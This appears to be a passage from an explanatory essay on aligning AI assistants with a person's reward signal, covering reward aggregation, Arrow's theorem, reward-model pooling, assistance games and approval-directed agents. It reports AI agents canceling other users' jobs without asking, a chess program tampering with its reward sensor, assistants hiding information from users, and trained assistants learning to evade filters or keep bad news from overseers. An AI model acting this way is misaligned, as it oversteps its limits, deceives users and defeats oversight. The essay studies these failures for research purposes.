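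Other people's assistants may not provide much protection either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate AI agent with having a single agent serve everyone. In one simulation, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible total value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run.

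In a simulated clinic, separate agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the same rules: don't put off an urgent patient by offering an alternative, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%. This supports the defense by showing that separate assistants can serve a group well. But these agents followed their instructions, whereas an assistant that maximized Ana's signal would follow a common rule only when doing so benefited her.

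Assistants built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), language models that received the same warning responded alike, which left the group much worse off. In one mixed group with a high share of agents, journeys averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents.

The defense fails for anyone who has no assistant, such as people who can't afford one or haven't been born yet. It also fails if Ana's assistant can outwit Ben's or hide what it does from the courts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing assistants to meet standards that suit their role and that everyone with a stake has agreed on. Ana's assistant could still work for Ana, but her signal would no longer be its only objective.

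### Adding signals together

An AI could instead use everyone's signals. Butlin mentions an AI that serves the public by learning what many people value and promoting an aggregate of it. Suppose Ana and Ben's town is choosing between two policies. Policy A would give Ana a reward of 8 and Ben 3, and policy B would give Ana 2 and Ben 5. Adding the rewards, A wins by 11 to 7. But if Ben's rewards are measured in units one-fifth the size, his numbers are five times as large and B wins by 27 to 23.

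Nothing Ben does can reveal which units are right. In Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the starting point is that replacing every reward r with cr + d, where c is positive, makes no relevant difference to the learning problem. The discounted return changes like this:

G(new) = cG + d/(1 − γ)

Every plan's return is multiplied by the same c and increased by the same amount, so the best plan is still the best. In the choir example, the returns were 5.71 for television and 6.56 for the choir. Multiplied by five, they are 28.55 and 32.80, and the choir still wins. The prediction errors are five times as large too, and so are the values they correct. (Adding d can matter if a plan affects how long the learner lives, because a longer life then collects more of it. The formula assumes that rewards continue forever.)

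Multiplying people's rewards instead of adding them solves part of the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called *Nash welfare*, as a way to favor outcomes that are good for everyone over ones that are very good for some and bad for others. Multiplying also keeps the size of Ben's units from affecting which outcome is chosen, though the zero point of each person's scale still matters.

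| Method | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 8 + 3 = 11 | 2 + 5 = 7 | A |
| Add, with Ben's rewards times five | 8 + 15 = 23 | 2 + 25 = 27 | B |
| Multiply | 8 × 3 = 24 | 2 × 5 = 10 | A |
| Multiply, with Ben's rewards times five | 8 × 15 = 120 | 2 × 25 = 50 | A |
| Multiply, with 10 added to each of Ana's rewards | 18 × 3 = 54 | 12 × 5 = 60 | B |

The developers could also put everyone on the same scale by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. If A and B are the only policies, they tie at 1 each. Now suppose someone proposes policy C, which nobody wants and which would give Ana 2 and Ben −5. Ana's scores don't change, but Ben's score for A rises from 0 to 0.8 because A is much better for him than C. Adding C therefore breaks the tie, and A wins by 1.8 to 1.

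Measuring both brains in the same units would not settle the matter. If certain neurons fire 20 times a second when Ben eats a pastry and 10 times a second when Ana does, he does not necessarily get twice the reward. Ana may have more of these neurons, or the cells that receive their signals may be more sensitive than Ben's. *Born this way?* describes one study in which people with antisocial personalities had less sensitive dopamine receptors, so the same amount of dopamine would presumably have had less effect on them. Even if researchers could correct for all such differences, they would know only how strongly each brain was responding. They would still need a theory of welfare to say whether a stronger response means that Ben is better off.

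Comparisons between people can still be meaningful. If Ben has broken his leg and Ana has missed her bus, Ben is clearly worse off, and brain recordings might help in closer cases. But people who make such judgments assume a good deal about what matters in a life and how similar people are. The developers would have to make those assumptions too, and could not get them from the recordings.

### What Arrow's theorem shows

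To avoid comparing quantities, the developers could ask only how each person ranks the options. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what they could achieve this way. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
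- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent collective ranking. Suppose Ana ranks the options X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Marta ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The proposal to use only Ana's signal avoids this contradiction by dropping the condition that no one be a dictator and letting her ranking decide for everyone.

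Arrow's theorem does not show that groups can't make reasonable decisions, or that all methods of making them are equally bad. Korinek and Balwit note that people agree about many of the most important choices, such as whether to save lives, even if they can't agree on a complete ranking. They suggest that AI systems should respect this partial ranking, which societies often express as rights.

The theorem also doesn't rule out adding up rewards, because it is about rankings. If Ana's and Ben's rewards were on a common scale, adding them would satisfy the first and last conditions. It would break the second, because a sum depends on how much reward each person gets from X and Y as well as on how they rank them, but it would satisfy a looser version that allows this and still ignores every other option. However, the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility returns if each person's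 numbers are on a private scale. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 doesn't solve the problem, since policy C changed the order of A and B although nobody had changed their mind about either. The developers have no way to compare rewards between people, and measuring each person more precisely wouldn't give them one.

### What happens when developers pool judgments

AI companies already combine many people's judgments when they train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, often without deliberately choosing a rule. The usual method assumes that each answer a has a true score u(a), and that a person prefers a to b with this probability:

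P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The closer the scores are, the closer the probability is to 50%. The method thus treats disagreement as noise, even though people may want different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this method ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

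| Answer | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives Y the highest score, although most people prefer X. This may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks Y last. But if the developers leave out Z, which nobody ranks first, X wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the result can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the data. People also have a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

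A Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of the comparisons. No method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a population evenly split between strong opposite preferences can give the same data as one where nobody cares.

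Perfect models of everyone's reward signals would contain the missing information about strength, but only on each person's own scale. They could show that the grant matters more to a low-income student than almost anything else the chatbot might mention. The developers would still need a common scale to say that the grant matters 20 times as much to that student as the annoyance does to someone else.

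Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The rate fell to 13% when the new model judged each answer by the low end of its range, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. Judging by the low end gives more weight to people who strongly object, which is often wise, but developers make that choice.

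### A reward model for each person

Other researchers avoid the single score. No one person gives enough feedback to train a reward model from scratch, so many recent methods learn a few reward functions that everyone shares and then estimate how much weight each person gives to each function. Suppose there are two, one for brevity and one for encouragement. A blunt reply scores 6 for brevity and 1 for encouragement, and a warm one scores 2 and 8. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her total is 5.0 for the blunt reply and 3.2 for the warm one. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, Ben's totals are 2.5 and 6.2.

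*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) uses components that people can interpret, and adapts them to one user with about 50 examples. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn the shared components without knowing who gave which feedback, then fit them to new users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) concludes that such methods can work only if the people who provide the data are diverse enough. If hardly anyone in the data shares one of Ana's tastes, the shared components may leave it out. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses people's past interactions to test how well reward models follow individual preferences.

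These methods make a target like Ana's easier to build, and they suit a reply that only she will read. Halpern and colleagues warn that the methods could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A model that predicts what each user approves of could also more easily identify users whose approval is easy to game.

*Pluralistic* methods are meant to represent many people at once. An AI with several reward models can offer a range of answers, draft a statement that most people could accept, or vary its answers in proportion to people's views. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), personalized reward models act as a jury whose membership changes over time. *Nash learning from human feedback* is designed to find a mixture of answers that no alternative would beat in a majority vote. With Ana, Ben and Marta's circular preferences, the AI would choose X, Y and Z a third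 of the time each.

Mixtures work well for a chatbot, which can give a different answer each time. But Ana and Ben's town can adopt only one policy, A or B, and if it chose by lottery, it would have to live with the result for years. A jury could vote instead, but someone would first have to decide who sits on it and how to count the votes.

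## Using the signal as evidence instead of as the goal

Most of the dangers so far arise because the assistant tries to make Ana's signal high. Its developers could keep the model but have the assistant try to find out what Ana cares about instead, using her signal as one clue. In the online discussion of *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), a commenter calls the signal's role *constitutive* when a high signal is itself the success, and *evidential* when the signal is only a clue. Pushing up an evidential signal directly would not give Ana what she cares about, just as heating a thermometer does not warm the house. The commenter adds that an agent unsure how far to trust the signal should hesitate before doing anything irreversible.

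### A game with a hidden objective

The standard formal version of this idea is the *assistance game*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function. That function depends on a parameter θ (theta), which stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ and the assistant doesn't, so the assistant gives each possible θ a probability and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

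P(θ given the observation) = P(observation given θ) × P(θ) / P(observation)

Suppose the assistant starts out 50% confident that Ana values Marta's visits. If she does, her signal rises after a real visit with probability 0.8. If she doesn't, it still rises with probability 0.2, perhaps because Marta brings cake. Marta visits and the signal rises, so the assistant's confidence becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

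A pulse from an electrode raises the signal with probability 0.99 whether or not Ana values the visits. After a pulse, the confidence is:

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.5

The assistant has learned nothing and does not value a high signal in itself, so it has no reason to use the electrode.

The assistant does have a reason to experiment with real visits. Suppose a visit is worth 6 if Ana values it and −2 if she doesn't, and an evening with a book is worth 3 either way. At 50% confidence that she values visits, a visit is worth 2 on average, so the book looks better. But if the signal rises during a trial visit, the confidence rises to 80% and later visits are worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 each. If it doesn't rise, the confidence falls to 20% and the assistant goes back to books. The trial visit is worth 1 less than a book on average, but it raises the expected value of each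 later evening from 3 to 3.7, so it is worthwhile if there are at least two more evenings.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The electrode was harmless in this example because somebody had entered 0.99 twice. They had to know already that a pulse raises the signal whatever Ana values. A perfect model of her signal doesn't contain that knowledge, because it predicts the signal in every situation but doesn't relate the signal to θ.

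With a perfect model, the assistant wouldn't need to wait. It could predict how Ana's signal would respond to every possible visit, so on the first day it would have all the evidence the signal could ever provide. It still wouldn't know how to interpret that evidence, and repeated visits wouldn't help. Two visits that each raised the signal would increase the assistant's confidence from 50% to 94% if they were independent evidence, but they aren't independent if the cake raised the signal both times. The assistant also wouldn't know whether to explain Ana's choices by errors in her planner or by her reward function.

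If the likelihoods are wrong, the assistant can again have a reason to manipulate the signal. Suppose it uses likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 for every rise in the signal, whatever caused it. It also knows that a pulse during Marta's visit is 99% certain to raise the signal, and that it will then become 80% confident that Ana values the visit. It therefore calculates that the pulse increases the value of the visit from 2 to about 4.35, although nothing about Ana or Marta has changed. A more accurate model of the signal slightly strengthens this incentive, because it makes the rise more certain.

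*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes a chess program with the same fault. The program treats winning as its more likely goal, but assigns a probability of one third to the hypothesis that it should lose. If it loses and sets its own sensor to report a reward of 1, only that hypothesis can explain the reward. The program predicts that it will then be certain its goal was to lose, so it loses on purpose.

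Everitt and Hutter propose a constraint that removes the incentive to tamper. The program may take an action only if its prediction of the reward matches what its beliefs about the goal imply. The program is certain that an altered sensor will report 1, but its beliefs about the goal give that reward a probability of only one third, so it may not alter the sensor. In Ana's case, the assistant would be 99% sure of a rise that its beliefs about her goals made only 50% likely. An advantage of the constraint is that designers don't have to list every way of tampering. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two sets of predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered. How to guarantee that agreement is an open question.

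### Crediting approval to what the person believed

An AI can also interpret feedback better by asking what the person thought was happening. The people who approved of the robot hand's fake grasp, for example, believed that it was holding the object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that an AI should model such beliefs and interpret the feedback as a response to what the person believed.

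In their theory, a person's belief about an AI's behavior is a list of numbers that give the strength of each feature the person thinks is present. Suppose an assistant tells Ana it has booked her flight, but the booking has failed, and she rates it 10. An AI that credits the rating to what happened learns that a failed booking with a cheerful message is worth 10. An AI that models her belief credits the 10 to a booked flight and scores the failed booking at 0.

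Feedback can still be ambiguous. If Ana always believes that a flight is both booked and cheap, the AI can't tell from her ratings how much she cares about each. But the AI doesn't need an exact model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a more general model gives the right answer if it is *complete*, which roughly means broad enough to include the person's real beliefs and values without adding new ambiguities. They suggest that existing AI models might provide one, but have not tested this.

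The same method could make Ana's reward signal much more useful. If her signal rises during a simulated visit, the assistant can attribute the rise to her belief that Marta has come and assign the simulation no value. This moves the assistant's target from her perceptions toward the state of the world. But the developers would still have to decide which features of a visit matter to her.

### Assistance games in practice

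For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees a house plan and starts building, and the assistant has to guess the plan and help.

A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The new method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next move, then searches ahead using those predictions. Alongside a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real people rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained partly by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone removed a block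 or two that the assistant had put in the wrong place, it often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

The likelihoods mattered here too. Simulated people who played almost perfectly were poor predictors of how real people built, and the researchers got the best assistants by combining imitation of real players with planning. The assistant could also check its guesses against the true plans during training, which an assistant can't do for Ana because nobody has a plan of what she values.

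*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to assistants based on language models, which can ask the user directly. The assistant asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than the question inconveniences the user. If Ana would answer truthfully about Marta, then with the numbers above, asking first is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and the best option without asking is worth 3. The assistant should therefore ask unless the inconvenience to Ana is greater than 1.5.

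On a test of household tasks, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Language models without the method asked less often the longer they reasoned. But the users in these tests were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that trustworthy priors and likelihoods may not exist for goals expressed in ordinary language, so their method has a language model propose goals and score how well each fits the conversation.

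A person can also deliberately help the assistant infer their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a single action is enough to reveal the goal, if the person chooses the action to be informative and the robot interprets it that way. For example, someone who could start with either of two blocks might pick the one that only the intended design needs. Ana can't use her reward signal like this because she doesn't choose it, so what she says and does can be better evidence than even a noise-free recording of her brain.

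*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, a person and an assistant who use them earn, on average, at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but the changes can't depend on what has happened in the game. Ana's love of singing breaks that condition because it began when the assistant suggested the choir.

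An assistant that shares a person's goal isn't always open with them, either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines when an assistant would take actions that leave the person less informed. For instance, it might hide the prices on a menu to learn which dish Ana likes best.

### Whether there is a hidden goal to find

An assistance game assumes that the person already knows θ. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the planner ambiguity with Mindermann, objects that people have no complete reward function to know. They have clear preferences about familiar situations, and a fuller set has to be constructed from these. Armstrong imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked again. If the AI assumes that people know their own reward functions, it starts to maximize money. If it assumes that the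 answer is a simplification, it asks whether the person would still want the money if everyone despised them and there was nothing to buy.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection by arguing that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If Ana's career and her old friendship are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought some values are, more evidence will only make an assistant more confident about a trade-off that doesn't exist.

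*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes part of the assumption by replacing θ with a changing list of goals in plain language, so that "buy cake ingredients" can become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain "no dairy". This suits people who work out what they want as they talk. But the reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies, so an assistant that could influence the list might prefer goals that are easy to satisfy.

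In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), the person is in much the same position as the assistant. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but it was disappointing", as if they could be wrong about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people use reward as evidence to correct such mistakes. In their example, someone enjoys a Mexican dish, feels disgust on learning that it is made of ant larvae, and then decides on reflection that the disgust is only an automatic reaction to insects. That reaction explains the bad signal, so the signal is weaker evidence about the person's values, just as the electrode explained the rise in Ana's signal.

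*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by the same two writers, extends this to drugs. People know that drugs can distort reward, so they can treat a rush as a fault in the signal instead of as evidence about their values. A commenter replies that some people take a drug, love it and conclude that they value it. Whether someone calls the rush a fault may depend on whether they like the idea of being a person who takes the drug. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that their account could turn out not to fit people, because a person has values in their sense only if a consistent set of values compactly summarizes the person's rewards.

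An assistant in such a game is safer while it is uncertain about what Ana values, because it accepts correction to learn more. Once it thinks it has learned everything, it no longer has that reason to accept correction. If someone gave it a perfect model of Ana's signal and told it that the model settled what she valued, they would remove the uncertainty that made it cautious.

### Asking for a person's judgment

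The developers could instead rely on what Ana decides when she thinks about a plan. In 2014, Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate rather than aiming at an outcome.

The rating must reflect the overseer's opinion before the action has any effect. If the assistant considers putting an electrode in Ana's brain, it must go by her current opinion, and she would presumably refuse. The chatbots that learned from thumbs-up clicks had a different incentive, because their users gave feedback after the chatbots had influenced them.

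A perfect model would help Ana judge well. If she is inclined to reject the choir because she expects the first rehearsal to be awful, the assistant can tell her that it will be and that she will probably love the third. But the model can't replace her judgment. If the developers described each plan to her and recorded her signal while she listened, they would measure how pleasant she found the description, and the assistant would have a reason to make bad plans sound appealing. Ana also can't assess a plan she doesn't understand. Christiano hoped that overseers could use AI assistance to evaluate actions too complicated for them to evaluate alone.

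Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is more ambitious. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were, then act on those wishes where different people's wishes agree. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.

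The model could contribute more here than it does to approval. A better-informed Ana would know, among other things, how rewarding something would be. Because reward trains values, the model could also help predict what she would come to want after ten years of singing, or of living alone. But it would predict just as accurately that a month on heroin would make her want heroin. Somebody has to decide that the singing counts as growth and the heroin as damage. Ana's view of who she wants to be can help with that decision, though she may hold that view only because of how she grew up. She might also reach different conclusions if she considered things in a different order, and a model of her reward signal wouldn't show which order was right.

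### Giving an AI social instincts of its own

Byrnes doubts that assistance games would solve the hardest problems, partly because an AI that learns its own model of the world has no label on the part that represents a person, let alone the part that represents the person's values. He would rather give the AI its own reward function, based on the instincts that make people care about each other.

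Byrnes calls most reward functions in AI *behaviorist* because they depend only on an AI's visible behavior or the state of the world. Such a function can penalize lying only when the AI gets caught, so he expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. Human social rewards can depend on thoughts. In one of Byrnes's examples, a supernatural being offers him a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. No one will ever know, and he will never see the aliens, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant, as immediately as stubbing a toe.

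Byrnes's explanation starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. When another person is present, these detectors train a model that recognizes people. The training pauses when nobody is there, but the model still responds to thoughts about people. If the training continued, the brain would learn that an absent friend's pain has no consequences and gradually stop reacting to it. Byrnes calls one of the resulting rewards *sympathy* and another *approval*. People get the approval reward from impressing someone they admire and, more weakly, from imagining that person's reaction. He thinks that someone might imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day, and that the result is pride.

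An AI with working sympathy would have a reason to help the neighbor whose troubles Ana never hears about, as long as it thought about the neighbor. That would fix one of the worst faults of an assistant that serves only her reward signal.

Byrnes acknowledges that he has not yet combined his five ways of thinking about the problem into one account, let alone a program. His account of the brain circuits is a sketch that needs experiments and detailed wiring maps. Nobody knows how strong each drive should be, and people in whom a drive is extremely strong or weak often have serious psychological problems. Developers could try different strengths, but an AI that behaved well in a test might turn out to feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans. The instincts can also encourage unkindness. In another of Byrnes's examples, someone feels proud of mocking a stranger's unfashionable jeans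 because he imagines his friends enjoying it.

This proposal might gain more than the others from a perfect model of Ana's signal, if the model reproduced the mechanism in her brain and not just its output. Researchers could then see how her brain turns the thought of a suffering stranger into a negative signal. They would want to copy only that part, because an assistant with her whole reward function would want food, rest and admiration for itself.

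### The signal as a warning

The most modest use for the model is as an alarm. The assistant would pursue tasks that Ana had set, and would stop and check with her whenever the model predicted severe or lasting distress. This only requires a sharp drop in the signal to be a fairly reliable sign that something is wrong, which it probably is in ordinary life. For example, a drop could reveal that she hates an arrangement she is too polite to complain about. The original proposal requires much more, because the signal would have to add up everything good in her life and rank a simulated friend against a real one.

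The alarm shouldn't be a veto, because some distress is worth going through. It would go off before a dentist appointment, a funeral and perhaps the first choir rehearsal. It would also miss any harm that Ana doesn't feel, including nearly all harm to other people.

How well the alarm works depends on how the assistant chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose the assistant considers 1,000 plans, of which 50 are harmful. The alarm goes off for 80% of the harmful plans and 10% of the good ones, so 10 harmful and 855 good plans pass. If the assistant picks one of these at random, the chance of harm is 1.2%, down from 5% without the alarm. But if it picks the plan that saves Ana the most money, and the 10 harmful plans save more than any of the good ones because they cut corners she won't notice, it will pick a harmful plan every time, even though the alarm is just as accurate as before.

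Training can have a similar effect without any deliberate search. If developers penalize the assistant whenever the alarm goes off, it may learn to avoid distressing Ana, or it may learn to keep bad news from her. The booking chatbot similarly found a subtler tactic when a filter removed its lies. Developers can slow this down by keeping the alarm out of the assistant's reward and using it only to decide when a person should investigate. But if they discard every version of the assistant that sets off the alarm, they are still selecting for versions that don't set it off, which may include ones that keep bad news from Ana. They would need some other way to find out how she is, such as visiting her.
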